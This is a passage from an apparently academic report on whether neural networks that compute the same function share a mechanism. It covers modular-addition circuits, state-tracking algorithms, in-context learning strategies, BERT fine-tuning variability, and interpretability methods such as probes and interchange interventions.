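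For modular addition, there is at least a theory of why networks keep learning circles. In *Beyond Neural Collapse*, Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026) compare a circle with the arrangement that separates the answers as widely as possible, which would need 96 dimensions for 97 answers. They argue that the wider arrangement reduces the loss only slightly, while its extra weight decay penalty grows with the number of answers. If the output weights lie in one plane, spacing the answers evenly around a circle gives the lowest loss. This is the kind of explanation Batterman asks for, because it shows why many details don't matter. But the result covers only a single plane, and most trained transformers use several circles.

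### Different verdicts at different grains

Polger and Shapiro's conditions for multiple realization help to separate the claims in this dispute, although they were not written for neural networks. They require a difference in mechanism that contributes to the shared function and goes beyond individual variation. Whether networks trained on modular addition meet these conditions depends on how finely one describes the mechanism.

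| Description of the mechanism | Transformers with constant and ordinary attention | Disc and torus networks |
|---|---|---|
| Several circles, with their scores added | One kind | One kind |
| Shape of the inputs to the first ReLU layer | Mostly one kind | Two kinds |
| Response to small changes in the embeddings | Different on average, but overlapping | Two kinds |
| Individual weights | Different in every network | Different in every network |

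At the coarsest level of description, all these networks follow the same template, so there is no multiple realization. At the finest level, every network is different, but many of the differences are trivial, such as the order of the units.

Intermediate grains are more informative. The two kinds of transformer mostly share the disc, and their gradients vary along a continuum, so a sceptic can reasonably treat the remaining difference as individual variation. Disc and torus networks meet the conditions better. They differ in their phases, which are part of how each network finds the sum. On every measure that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used, the MLPs that add the embeddings are also far from those that receive them side by side.

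Ideal clocks and pizzas still show that modular addition is multiply realizable, since a person could build both by hand. But the published transformers are no longer a reliable example of multiple realization in trained networks. Discs and tori are a better example, although the experimenters produced that difference by choosing whether to add the embeddings before the first ReLU layer.

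## What decides which algorithm a network learns

Suppose someone has trained a network to add and wants to know whether it will give low-confidence answers for nearly opposite hours. If its training settings reliably produce pizza-like networks, she can expect this weakness without looking inside. Kim's local laws, each of which holds for only one kind of mechanism, would then be useful in practice, because she could tell from the settings which law applies. But if the same settings can produce different mechanisms, she has to either examine every network or, as Fodor would recommend, rely on generalizations that hold for all of them.

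### Attention and width

Zhong and colleagues also trained many networks whose attention was in between constant and ordinary. To do this, they replaced M, the matrix of proportions that ordinary attention computes, with

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J

where J is a matrix of ones. The number α is the attention rate, which runs from 0 for constant attention to 1 for ordinary attention. For example, a rate of 0.5 turns learned proportions of 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.95 and 0.55. The gap between them shrinks from 0.8 to 0.4, so the input has only half as much influence on how the network weighs the two hours.

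In one set of experiments, the networks had a single layer and a width (the length of each embedding) of 128, and the attention rate varied at random between 0 and 1. In another, the width also varied, from 32 to 512. Zhong and colleagues discarded networks that got any held-out sum wrong and, for the main comparison, networks without circular embeddings. They sorted the rest by whether gradient symmetricity was above 98% and whether distance irrelevance was below 0.6, both typical of networks that use the pizza algorithm.

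The pizza algorithm dominated at low attention rates and the clock algorithm at high ones, and the switch came at a higher attention rate in wider networks. Zhong and colleagues describe the boundary as almost linear in attention rate and width. They calculated it by logistic regression, which in its basic form always separates two groups of points with a straight line, so the boundary's shift with width is more informative than its straightness.

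Zhong and colleagues' explanation is that the clock algorithm relies on attention and the pizza algorithm on the linear layers. In a wider network, the linear layers work with longer lists of numbers, but each attention proportion is still a single number, so the linear layers gain more from the extra width. If this is right, a wide enough network should learn the pizza algorithm even with ordinary attention. They tested this with a width of 1,024 and, after several attempts, got a network with a gradient symmetricity of 99.5% and a distance irrelevance of 0.156, which clearly counts as the pizza algorithm by their criteria. This fits the explanation, but the need for several attempts suggests that these settings make the pizza algorithm possible without guaranteeing it.

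The shift from pizzas to clocks also appeared in networks that used a smoother function than the ReLU, had separate embeddings for the two hours, or received an equals sign in the input, so it doesn't depend on one exact set-up. But it only applies to networks with circular embeddings, which were a minority. Networks without circles also appeared at low attention rates, and the boundary between pizzas and clocks doesn't predict when they will.

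Researchers also disagree about how to interpret the two measures whose scores the boundary separates. If both kinds of transformer mostly share one mechanism, as Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue, the boundary may only mark where a gradual change crosses a chosen cut-off. The attention rate would still help to predict how a network's confidence depends on the difference between the two hours, whether or not the networks on either side should be given different names.

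### The learning rule

The optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes, can also affect which algorithm a network learns. *Grokking Can Be Steered* compares networks that had the same data and starting weights but different learning rules. A learning rule here is the optimizer plus the method that calculates how much each unit should change.

The main networks had two hidden layers of 256 ReLU units each and learned to add on a 31-hour clock from 60% of the pairs. To measure how widely a network spreads the work, the researchers took the overall size of each first-layer unit's outgoing weights, a₁, a₂ and so on, and calculated an effective number of units:

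(a₁ + a₂ + …)² / (a₁² + a₂² + …)

Four units of equal strength give a count of 4. If two of them have no outgoing weights, the count is 2. Strengths of 3, 1, 0 and 0 give a count of 1.6.

With Adam, a widely used optimizer, the effective number of units was about 154 out of 256, and about 84 units had hardly any outgoing weight. The researchers then rescaled the gradients at every step so that each first-layer unit's gradient had the same size but kept its direction, which raised the effective number to 254. Accuracy on held-out pairs fell from 99.8% to 97.6%, or from about one mistake in 384 pairs to about nine, so these networks don't compute exactly the same function. But with 2,048 units per layer, both versions reached 99.8%, although one effectively used 332 units and the other 2,046. Networks can therefore differ in effective size without differing in accuracy.

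The cause was how weight decay was applied. In the reference set-up, the decay is part of the signal that Adam rescales to a standard size, so a unit with a weak gradient still takes full-sized steps, but these mostly shrink its weights. Leaving the gradients alone and making each unit's decay proportional to its gradient gave the same effective number of units, 254. When the gradient and decay were scaled together, which kept their ratio the same, the network used only about 147 units. With AdamW, a version of Adam that applies the decay directly to the weights, the network effectively used 91% of its units even without equalizing.

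Seven of the eight alternatives to Adam followed the same pattern, leaving between 47% and 61% of the units in effective use. The exception was Nero, which left 99% in use. Nero normalizes each unit's gradient separately and uses no weight decay.

*Grokking Can Be Steered* concludes that the learning rule changes the circuit but not the algorithm. It counts two networks as running the same algorithm if both represent the hours by waves of a few frequencies and score candidate c with a sum of terms of the form cos(w(a + b − c)). This formula explained only 57% of the variance in the logits of the reference networks and 42% in the equalized ones, but the fitted formula got every held-out pair right when used in place of the network. The researchers also ruled out the pizza algorithm. Its formula explained at most another 0.12% of the variance when added to the fit, compared with 19% for artificial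 pizza logits, and distance irrelevance was above 0.97 in every network.

These checks don't rule out tori, which also have high distance irrelevance. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found tori in networks that received their inputs side by side, as these networks received the two hours. So "the same algorithm" here means the same general method of adding with waves, and the networks may still combine the hours in different ways. The reference and equalized networks also differed within that method. With only their six strongest input frequencies, the reference networks still got 86% of the held-out pairs right, but the equalized networks got 69%.

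The difference in size can matter when a network is later damaged or retrained. When the researchers repeatedly deleted the unit whose loss would do the most damage, accuracy fell below 50% after 23 deletions in the concentrated networks and 61 in the distributed ones. But when they deleted the weakest units first, the concentrated networks could lose 62% of their units before accuracy fell below 90%, while the distributed ones could lose only 20%. The concentrated networks also learned subtraction in 640 rounds of further training, compared with 1,540 for the distributed networks and 1,410 for a new network, largely because they had nearly unused units available.

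### Two ways to keep track of a shuffle

Modular addition is an unusually simple task, but different mechanisms for the same task also appear in language models that must track a changing situation. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained models to follow three or five objects through up to 100 rearrangements and give their order after each one. They chose this task because many others, such as simulating finite automata, reduce to the five-object version.

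Some models used what Li and colleagues call the associative algorithm, which combines neighbouring rearrangements into longer stretches. The first round produces stretches of two, and each later round doubles their length, so seven rounds are enough for 100 rearrangements. Li and colleagues found no evidence that models applied the rearrangements one at a time.

Other models learned what Li and colleagues call the parity-associative algorithm, which uses a shortcut first. Any rearrangement can be made by swapping two objects at a time, and the number of swaps it takes is either always odd or always even, a property called parity. To find the parity of the whole sequence of rearrangements, a model only has to count the odd ones, in any order, which takes few layers. Three objects can be in six orders, and knowing the parity rules out three of them. The model then works out which of the remaining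 three is correct by combining stretches of the sequence as before.

They distinguished the two algorithms by several methods, which agreed. For example, they trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the parity from a model's internal values. The probes succeeded from an early layer onwards in the parity-associative models, but only at the last layer or not at all in the associative models. The early layers of the parity-associative models also had attention heads that gave far more weight to odd rearrangements. In one such model, a head did this at about 90% of the sequence lengths tested, while the highest figure in a comparable associative model was about 3%. Li and colleagues caution that both algorithms are idealized, and that a model could pass these tests and still differ from the algorithms in its details.

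Both types were almost perfect on sequences up to about the length they had trained on. Beyond that, the associative models generally stayed accurate to greater lengths, while the parity-associative models often still got the parity right at lengths where they got the order wrong. The two types therefore compute nearly the same function on the training lengths but differ on longer sequences.

Li and colleagues then looked at what decides whether a model learns the associative or the parity-associative algorithm. Model size made little difference, while model family and starting weights mattered more. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they had already trained on ordinary text and the parity-associative one if they started from random weights. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two algorithms in both cases.

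Earlier training on artificial data was a much better predictor. Models that first learned to predict only the parity later learned the parity-associative algorithm, even pretrained Pythia models, which otherwise favoured the associative algorithm. Li and colleagues also trained new models on meaningless documents in which rearrangements served as words, with some words more common in some documents than in others. All of these models then learned the associative algorithm. Documents made of uniformly random words had no effect, so the statistical pattern must have mattered. It is unclear why this pattern should favour one algorithm over the other.

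### Memorizing and generalizing in context

Training data also affect in-context learning, in which a language model learns a task from examples in its input without any change to its weights. Suppose a model that predicts the colour of the next ball from an urn was trained on only two urns, one with 90% red balls and the other with 10%, and is now given six red balls and four blue ones. One strategy, called memorizing, is to infer which of the two urns the balls are likely to have come from. The mostly red urn is 81 times as likely, so the chance of another red ball is about 89%. Another strategy, called generalizing, is to treat the urn as new and estimate its contents from the ten balls alone, which gives about 58% if every mixture was equally likely beforehand. Memorizing does better than generalizing on the training urns but worse on most others.

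*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment on this choice. In each task, a hidden rule multiplied eight input numbers by fixed weights and added up the results, plus some noise. A transformer saw up to 16 examples and had to predict the next output. It behaved as if the hidden rule had to be one of the training rules when there were few of them, and as if any rule were possible when there were many. The switch came between 16,384 and 32,768 training rules. Below this threshold, training on more examples of each rule made the transformer memorize more closely, and above it, more examples improved generalization. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold, while more layers or longer embeddings raised it.

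Some tasks allow more than two strategies. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences of ten symbols, in which each symbol set the probabilities of the next. The training data contained between 4 and 2,048 sets of these probabilities. The paper describes the models' behaviour as a mixture of four algorithms, which either memorize or generalize, and use either how often each symbol occurs or which symbols follow which. Performance on new sets improved abruptly when the training data contained about 64 sets. With 128 sets, the models learned to handle new sets after about 600 training steps, then gradually got worse at them while staying good at the training sets. The paper concludes that it may not be possible to make claims about in-context learning that hold in every setting.

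Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, nevertheless found a formula that predicts the mixture. They studied urns, the regression task and a classification task, and modelled each network's predictions as a weighted average of the memorizing and generalizing ones. The weights depend on the odds in favour of memorizing:

log-odds = γ Nˢ ΔL − (K_M^β − K_G^β) log 2

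N is the amount of training and ΔL is how much better memorizing does on the training tasks. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the two strategies, measured by the compressed size of the code and data each one needs. Memorizing is more complex because it has to store every training task. The constants γ, s and β have to be fitted.

Early in training the complexity term dominates, so networks generalize. As N grows, the advantage of memorizing catches up slowly, because s is less than 1. If s were ½, doubling the complexity term would quadruple the training needed before networks switched to memorizing. More training tasks therefore delay the switch more than proportionally, as Wurgaft and colleagues also observed.

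The formula explained 97% of the variance in the networks' predictions for regression, agreed with 92% of their predictions for classification, and had a rank correlation of 0.97 with their predictions for urns. The work also casts doubt on a fixed threshold. In the urn task, networks kept drifting slowly towards memorizing even with many training urns, whereas Raventós and colleagues had reported that more training beyond the threshold only brings a network closer to generalizing. The apparent threshold may partly reflect when the experimenters stopped training.

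But Wurgaft and colleagues identified the strategies from the networks' outputs, not their weights. Memorizing and generalizing are different functions because they give different answers for a new urn, so the choice between them isn't a case of multiple realization. Several mechanisms could implement each strategy, and the formula would not distinguish them.

### How well the causes predict the mechanism

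| Cause | How well it predicts the outcome | How the rival solutions compare |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Well for attention rate and width, away from the boundary; model family helps only for Pythia, together with pretraining | Same answer to every sum, or nearly the same answers up to the training length |
| Training data | Very well for training on parity or artificial documents, and for the number of tasks | Nearly the same answers up to the training length, or different answers on new tasks |
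| Optimizer and weight decay | Very well for the size of the circuit | Similar accuracy, different response to damage |
| Length of training | Well for memorizing and generalizing, if the number of tasks is known | Different answers on new tasks |
| Random seed and order of the data | Not at all in advance | Nearly the same answers up to the training length |

The effect of longer training varies. The circuits in *Grokking Can Be Steered* stayed the same size when the researchers extended training from 20,000 to 200,000 rounds, but they changed when the learning rule did. After a switch from ordinary Adam to equalized gradients, a finished network spread the computation over more than 95% of its units within 300 rounds. After the opposite switch, the circuit was still shrinking after 30,000 rounds, so its size at that point depended on the network's history as well as its current rule. Zhong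 and colleagues found that a network with ordinary attention had a pizza-like pattern in its logits early in training and gradually lost it.

The influence of chance also varies widely between cases. With the same learning rule, the share of units in effective use varied by only about two percentage points between random starts, compared with a difference of almost 40 points between ordinary and equalized gradients. Knowing the learning rule is therefore enough to predict the size of the circuit quite accurately. But Li and colleagues found both state-tracking algorithms among models that differed only in the order of their training data. The order determines which algorithm these models learn, but nobody knows how to predict the result without running the training.

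Kim's local laws look practical where the training settings predict the mechanism. If pretrained Pythia models usually learn the associative algorithm, findings about how that algorithm fails should apply to the next such model, and a researcher can use them without examining the model's internals. But such a law is as much about the training recipe as the mechanism. Block's point about peculiarities inherited from a common ancestor applies here, because a model trained with a new recipe may learn a different algorithm even if it performs equally well on the original task.

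The formula for in-context learning is closer to what Fodor had in mind, since it predicts a network's outputs without using the weights. Its form held for three tasks and for networks of several widths, but its constants depend on the task and the network. For example, the penalty for complexity was smaller in wider networks, which memorized more. The formula would be stronger evidence for autonomy if Wurgaft and colleagues had shown that the networks it covers use different mechanisms.

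Training settings predict the algorithm least well for GPT-2 models, which are about equally likely to learn the associative or the parity-associative one. A failure rate for these models as a group is therefore an average over two mechanisms, like the cancer risk in Sober's example of two kinds of cigarette. Researchers can still tell the models apart early in training by their mistakes. Associative models improve on the parity and the full order together, while parity-associative models first learn the parity for the whole length of the sequence and only later the order. Li and colleagues classified most of their models from behaviour after 10,000 training steps, but they could rely on this only because they had already examined the internals of some models of each type.

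## Whether findings carry over between networks that behave alike

Kim's jade argument implies that findings about one network are no guide to another that works differently, even if both do the same task. Researchers can test this. They take networks that do a task equally well, measure some other property in a few of them, and use the result to predict the rest. The predictions will be good if the property varies little from network to network. A simple gauge is the typical difference between two networks picked at random, which is about 1.4 times the standard deviation. (Strictly, this is the root-mean-square difference.)

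### Inputs like the training data

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a particular task, which here was to decide whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. All the copies had the same starting weights except in a small final classifier, and they saw the same examples in different orders. On new sentence pairs from the same source, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

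The copies also made many of the same mistakes. On average, two copies gave the same answer to 93.1% of the pairs. If their errors had been independent, they would have agreed on about 72%. Of the 9,815 pairs, 526 were answered wrongly by all 100 copies. Some of these pairs had doubtful labels, and others required counting or knowledge of the world, such as the length of a forearm. A researcher who knew one copy's errors could therefore predict many of the others' errors without looking inside any of them.

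The common starting weights may explain part of this agreement. But *The MultiBERTs* (2021) reports that when researchers repeated BERT's training from different starting weights, the original model's scores on most benchmark tasks fell within the range of the new copies' scores. So the scores, at least, don't depend on one particular set of starting weights.

### Unfamiliar inputs

McCoy and colleagues then gave their 100 copies a test called HANS, which is designed to detect whether a model relies on shortcuts. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks whether the same words occur in both sentences will answer that it does. Guessing would give a score of 50%.

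| Type of sentence pair | Lowest score | Highest score | Typical difference between two copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 83.6% | 84.8% | Less than 1 point |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 24 points |
| Noun taken from a phrase such as "behind the manager" | 4% | 76% | 25 points |
| Passive sentence misread as active | 0% | 4% | About 1 point |

We learn little about how one copy will handle swapped subjects and objects from testing another. The copies had the same architecture, the same training data and nearly all the same starting weights, so most people would have put them in one kind. This makes the result worse for induction than Kim's argument requires. On passive sentences, however, one copy's failure is an excellent guide to the others', so unfamiliar inputs alone don't make induction fail.

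Deliberate attacks also carry over in part. *EFSG* (2020) describes a method for generating sentences that fool a fine-tuned BERT. Other copies fine-tuned in the same way misclassified nearly all of these sentences, but only about 40% in a grammar task and about 60% in a paraphrase task met the experiment's own criterion for fooling those copies.

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, tried to sort McCoy and colleagues' copies into groups within which findings would carry over. They moved in a straight line from one copy's weights to another's and measured the loss on ordinary sentence pairs along the way. The convexity gap is the most that the loss rises above a straight line drawn between its values at any two points on this path. Suppose the losses at five evenly spaced points are 0.5, 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5. No point has a higher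 loss than the two ends, but the middle is 0.1 higher than the points on either side, so the gap is 0.1.

Grouping the copies by this gap produced the two clusters described earlier, one of which largely ignored word order. The grouping used no HANS sentences, yet it predicted the HANS scores well, and better than the sharpness of each copy's minimum did. Sharpness is how steeply the loss rises when the weights change. This result supports Kim's idea of local laws, since a test of one copy is better evidence about copies in the same cluster than about the rest.

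But the clusters are not cleanly separate kinds, since copies near the boundary behaved a little like those on the other side. The clusters also differed in their scores on ordinary sentence pairs, so the copies weren't perfectly matched to begin with. Each cluster is a region of low loss, and no one has traced a mechanism that corresponds to it.

Image classifiers vary less. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of the classifier ResNet-50 that differed only in their random seed. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs barely predicted its accuracy on corrupted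 ones.

Still, every copy did badly on pixelated photographs. A researcher who tested only one copy could safely conclude that heavy pixelation severely hurts this type of classifier's performance, but it would be riskier to test one copy each of two similar types and conclude that one resists pixelation better.

D'Amour and colleagues also tested 30 copies of a much larger classifier. Its average accuracy was higher than ResNet-50's on every test, but accuracy still varied between copies. It varied most on low-contrast photographs, whereas ResNet-50's varied most on pixelated ones. Even a finding about which properties vary may therefore not carry over to another architecture.

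D'Amour and colleagues distinguish two reasons a network might fail on new inputs. Sometimes a bad habit improves its performance on the training data. For example, doctors had drawn ink marks around suspicious skin lesions in the photographs used to train one classifier, and the classifier learned to rely on the ink. Any classifier that does as well as possible on such photographs has to use the marks, so this failure should carry over to other classifiers trained on them. In other cases, two habits work equally well on the training data, and a network learns one or the other by chance. They call this underspecification, and found signs of it in medical classifiers too. Ten copies of a model that looks for diabetic eye disease varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test.

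None of these experiments used the much larger language models of 2025 and 2026, and repeating them at that scale would mean training the same large model many times. In Li, Guo and Andreas's 2025 experiments on tracking a shuffle, models that were nearly perfect on familiar lengths similarly differed on longer sequences, but those models were also small. The BERT experiments show that models with matching scores can differ greatly, but they don't show how large the differences are in current systems.

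### Noise, probes and similarity measures

The networks in these experiments had similar but not identical outputs. Braun and colleagues' two-layer linear networks allow a stricter test, because their theory gives every pair of weight matrices that solves a task equally well. They used it to work out which other properties all solutions share.

One such property concerns noise in the input. If random noise with variance σ² affects each input number, the expected loss rises by

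½σ² ‖W₂W₁‖²

where ‖W₂W₁‖² is the sum of the squared entries of the product W₂W₁. Only the product matters, so two networks that compute the same overall function are equally sensitive, however they divide the work between their layers. For example, the network with weights 2 and 3 and the one with weights 1 and 6 both multiply an error in the input by 6.

Nonlinear networks, too, respond identically to input noise, but only if their outputs match on the noisy inputs as well as the clean ones. Braun and colleagues showed this with ReLU networks trained to recognize handwritten digits. They altered the weights in ways that had no effect on the training images, for instance by changing the weights from a direction in input space that those images never used. If that direction is a pixel that is black in every image, noise lights up the pixel and the altered weights then affect the output. Rescaling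 units, adding idle ones and duplicating existing ones preserve the output for every possible input, and these changes made no difference to the effect of input noise.

Noise in the weights is different, as the rescaled ReLU unit showed. With suitably scaled noise in both layers of a linear network, the expected loss depends on

‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²

where X contains the training inputs, so that W₁X contains their hidden representations. Two networks that compute the same function can have different values of this sum.

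Probes, which read information from a network's internal values, have a similar problem. Braun and colleagues trained a linear decoder, a simple kind of probe, on one network's hidden layer, then changed the weights in small random steps that never affected the output. The decoder soon stopped working. The matrix G from the earlier example shows why. Before G is applied, a probe that reads the first hidden number gets 1 for the input (1, 0) and 0 for (0, 1). Afterward it gets 1 and 3, although the network's outputs have not changed.

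Measures of representational similarity can also mislead. One common method uses linear regression to predict one network's hidden values from another's, and researchers often take a good prediction as a sign that the two process information similarly. In Braun and colleagues' simulations, the quality of the prediction depended more on the networks' solution types than on whether they computed the same function. Good performance on a second dataset doesn't establish that networks process information similarly either, because Braun and colleagues proved that solutions with almost arbitrary hidden representations can have the lowest possible error on that dataset.

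The solutions most robust to weight noise have the smallest value of ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², and in all of them the training data determine the pattern of similarities between hidden representations. A researcher who finds this pattern in one such network can therefore expect it in another that is equally robust. A probe trained on one network may still fail on the other, because their representations can differ by a rotation, but aligning the representations first would solve this.

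Braun and colleagues suggest that pressure towards robust or small weights may explain why separately trained networks often develop similar representations. If so, the similarity comes from how people train networks, and a shared function alone doesn't guarantee it. Their analysis covers every solution but doesn't show how often training reaches the unusual ones.

### Further training

Developers often train a finished network further to give it a new skill or remove a fault. They would benefit from knowing whether a procedure that worked on one network will work on another equally accurate network.

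The concentrated and distributed networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered* were almost equally accurate at addition, but how long one group took to learn subtraction was a poor predictor of how long the other took.

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) studied whether fine-tuning can remove a shortcut that a classifier has learned. They trained classifiers on small photographs of ten kinds of object. In 60% of the training photographs, the position of a small box indicated the correct answer. They then fine-tuned the classifiers on 2,500 photographs without boxes, using either ordinary fine-tuning or their own method. On test photographs without boxes, the ordinary version scored 75.7% and the other 74.1%. When the researchers put boxes in random positions, the ordinary version fell to 23.6% while the other stayed at 73.4%. The ordinary version had kept the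 shortcut, which a test using only photographs without boxes would not have revealed.

Ordinary fine-tuning removed the shortcut under some settings but not others. A high learning rate, which changes the weights more at each step, could remove it but was also likely to damage useful features. Lubana and colleagues' method moves the weights until the loss rises along the straight line between them and the original weights, and trains the network to represent photographs similarly with or without boxes. It was less successful in a harder task with 100 kinds of object, where accuracy was still 65.0% with a helpful box and 42.7% without one.

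The method relies on a conjecture that two networks use different mechanisms if no straight line of low loss connects them, even after accounting for symmetries such as the order of the units. Lubana and colleagues proved this only for a simplified case with one hidden layer, though their experiments support it more widely. They define a network's mechanism as the set of input changes that don't affect its performance. In this report's terms, this describes the network's function on a wider range of inputs, so their classifiers matched on clean photographs but did not compute the same function.

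Kumar and colleagues' two networks, by contrast, do produce the same skull, pixel for pixel. When the researchers changed single weights in each, the evolved network was much better at varying one meaningful feature of the image at a time. Kumar and colleagues think that scattered representations also make later learning harder. If a network used separate parts for arithmetic in calculus and in physics, for example, a better method learned in one subject wouldn't help in the other. This is a hypothesis, and the comparison of skulls doesn't measure how fast either network learns. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that two representations can be equivalent to an observer and still respond differently when someone changes them.

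Lžičař (2026), in *Same Function, Different Mechanism*, tried to measure how differently two systems with identical predictions could change. Both add hours on a clock (modular addition). One is a lookup table that stores a separate list of scores for every pair of hours. The other uses one list for all pairs and scores each candidate answer only by its distance from the right one. On a seven-hour clock, correcting the table's entry for 3 + 5 leaves the other 48 sums unchanged, while any change to the shared list affects all 49.

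Lžičař counts the independent ways in which small changes can alter the predictions. With p hours, there are

p²(p − 1) for the lookup table

p − 1 for the shared list

The last factor is p − 1 rather than p because adding the same number to every score doesn't change the probabilities. The counts are 294 and 6 with seven hours, and 201,898 and 58 with 59 hours. Identical predictions therefore don't determine how a system will change when someone adjusts it.

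Lžičař also measured these counts in trained networks that got every sum right. At seven hours, an ordinary network had the full 294 and one with sharing built in had 6. Untrained networks with random weights had the same counts. The counts reflect the architecture and which changes the experimenter allows. When Lžičař allowed only shared changes to the ordinary network, its count also fell to 6. The experiment therefore doesn't show that training gave the networks different mechanisms, and Lžičař doesn't claim to predict how they would learn.

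### What the training objective explains

A property can carry over because the networks share a mechanism or because training pushes networks towards it whatever their mechanism. Scores on familiar inputs, a D property in Block's terms, are the clearest example of the second case. Gradient descent lowers the loss on the training data, and new examples from the same source test nearly the same thing.

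The relation between loss and scale may also carry over between networks. The average loss of language models on new text falls quite smoothly as developers increase model size, training data and computing power. Developers use this relation to estimate a large model's loss from smaller models before they train it, without knowing how any of them work. Because the estimate is a prediction about an untrained model, it goes beyond restating the task the models are trained on.

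A toy example shows how the data and the objective could produce such a curve. Suppose a model has to learn many separate facts, and the kth most common one comes up with probability 1/(k(k + 1)). The most common fact comes up half the time, the next a sixth of the time, and so on. Training favours common facts because they reduce the loss most. A model that has learned the n most common facts is then ignorant of the rest, which come up with a total probability of

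1/(n + 1)

With 9 facts the model fails 10% of the time, and with 99 facts 1% of the time. This holds however the model stores the facts, so it is the kind of explanation Batterman asks for. But the number of facts that fit into a model of a given size depends on how it stores them, so two architectures could have curves of the same shape and still need very different sizes to reach the same loss. Developers have to fit the constants of their curves to the architecture and the data, so a measured curve is only safe to extend to models built and trained in much the same way.

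The training objective explains less of a network's behavior when several strategies lower the loss equally. It doesn't determine whether a copy of BERT can tell subject from object when the two are swapped, so the copies vary in this ability. All the copies fail on passive sentences, but the reason is less clear. The training data may reward a shortcut that fails on these sentences, or the copies may have inherited the weakness from the same pretrained model. Fine-tuning separately pretrained models on the same task would help distinguish these explanations.

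| Finding about one network | Does it hold for another with the same function? |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and many of the errors on familiar inputs | Yes, when the networks train on similar data |
| Effect of noise in the input | Yes, if the networks also agree on the noisy inputs |
| Reliance on a shortcut that the training data reward | Usually, if the training data are the same |
| Behaviour on inputs for which the training data favour no particular habit | Not reliably |
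| Effect of noise in the weights | No, unless both networks are equally robust solutions of the kind Braun and colleagues describe |
| Probes and patterns of representational similarity | No, with the same exception, though probes also need the representations lined up |
| Speed and side effects of further training | No |
| How loss falls with scale | Perhaps the shape of the curve, but not its constants |

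Fodor's autonomy is a reasonable working assumption for the properties in the first two rows. For shortcuts and scaling curves, a researcher needs to know the training data or recipe as well as the function, but not necessarily the mechanism. Two networks that agree on every possible input can still respond differently to weight noise, probes and further training. To carry over findings about these, a researcher has to examine the second network, repeat the test on it, or have good evidence that the same training reliably produces the same mechanism.

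## How far experiments can identify a network's mechanism

To find out whether two networks share a mechanism, a researcher has to identify the mechanism in each. That can be difficult even for one network, because several explanations of it may pass all the usual tests. This doesn't necessarily mean that the function is multiply realized, because the network may still have only one mechanism. Some of its parts may be redundant, or the tests may be too lenient to rule out a wrong explanation.

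Suppose each of three units adds 1 to a score whenever the right answer is yes, and the network answers yes if the total is above ½. Any one, any two or all three of the units are enough, so seven different sets of units reproduce every answer. But the network has one mechanism, which adds up three numbers.

### Exhaustive searches of small networks

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit by deleting everything else and checking the answers. They found 85 circuits that made no mistakes. They then described each circuit as a series of logic gates, such as AND and OR, by matching the activity of every unit to the output of a gate. On average, 536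 descriptions fitted each circuit perfectly.

Méloux and colleagues also started from algorithms and looked for them in the network. One way to compute exclusive or is to check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1. Another is to check whether only the first is 1, then whether only the second is, and accept either. They searched for units whose activity could stand for the intermediate results of these algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

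Larger networks had even more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of described circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had just one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. This resembles Cao's point that richer functions leave fewer possible mechanisms, but the experiment counts explanations of an existing mechanism.

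The totals exaggerate the problem, because adding a harmless connection to a working circuit produces another working circuit, and the same algorithm found in two places counts as two explanations. The two algorithms for exclusive or are harder to dismiss. Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not mind having several explanations. But having several matters for multiple realization, because if one network can fit either algorithm, then finding the first in one network and the second in another doesn't show that the networks run different algorithms.

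### Interchange interventions

The 159 matches come from a test called the interchange intervention, in which an experimenter copies some internal values from one run of a network into another. *Same behavior, different mechanism* applies this test to recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time and carry hidden values forward. The networks' task was to output whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even.

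Suppose a network reads 101 in one run and 100 in another. The experimenter copies the values of a few hidden units from the second run into the first, then continues the first run with 110. Without the copying, the network has read four 1s and outputs "even". If the copied units carry whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, the network should now continue as if it had started with 100 and output "odd".

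Internal experiments can distinguish systems that no amount of behavioural testing can. For example, the looped system and the chain match exactly at a delay of two steps. Every result of a behavioural test at this delay is equally likely in both, so collecting more results does not help to tell them apart.

Suppose the experimenter switches units 1 and 3 on and units 2 and 4 off, then records unit 2 one step later. In the chain, unit 2 copies unit 1, so it is on with probability of about 0.70. In the looped system, unit 2 comes on when an odd number of the other three units are on. Two of them are on, so unit 2 should stay off, and the probability that it comes on anyway is only 0.20. Finding it off therefore multiplies the odds of the loop over the chain by about 2.6. Even with a sensor that errs 10% of the time, recording one interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

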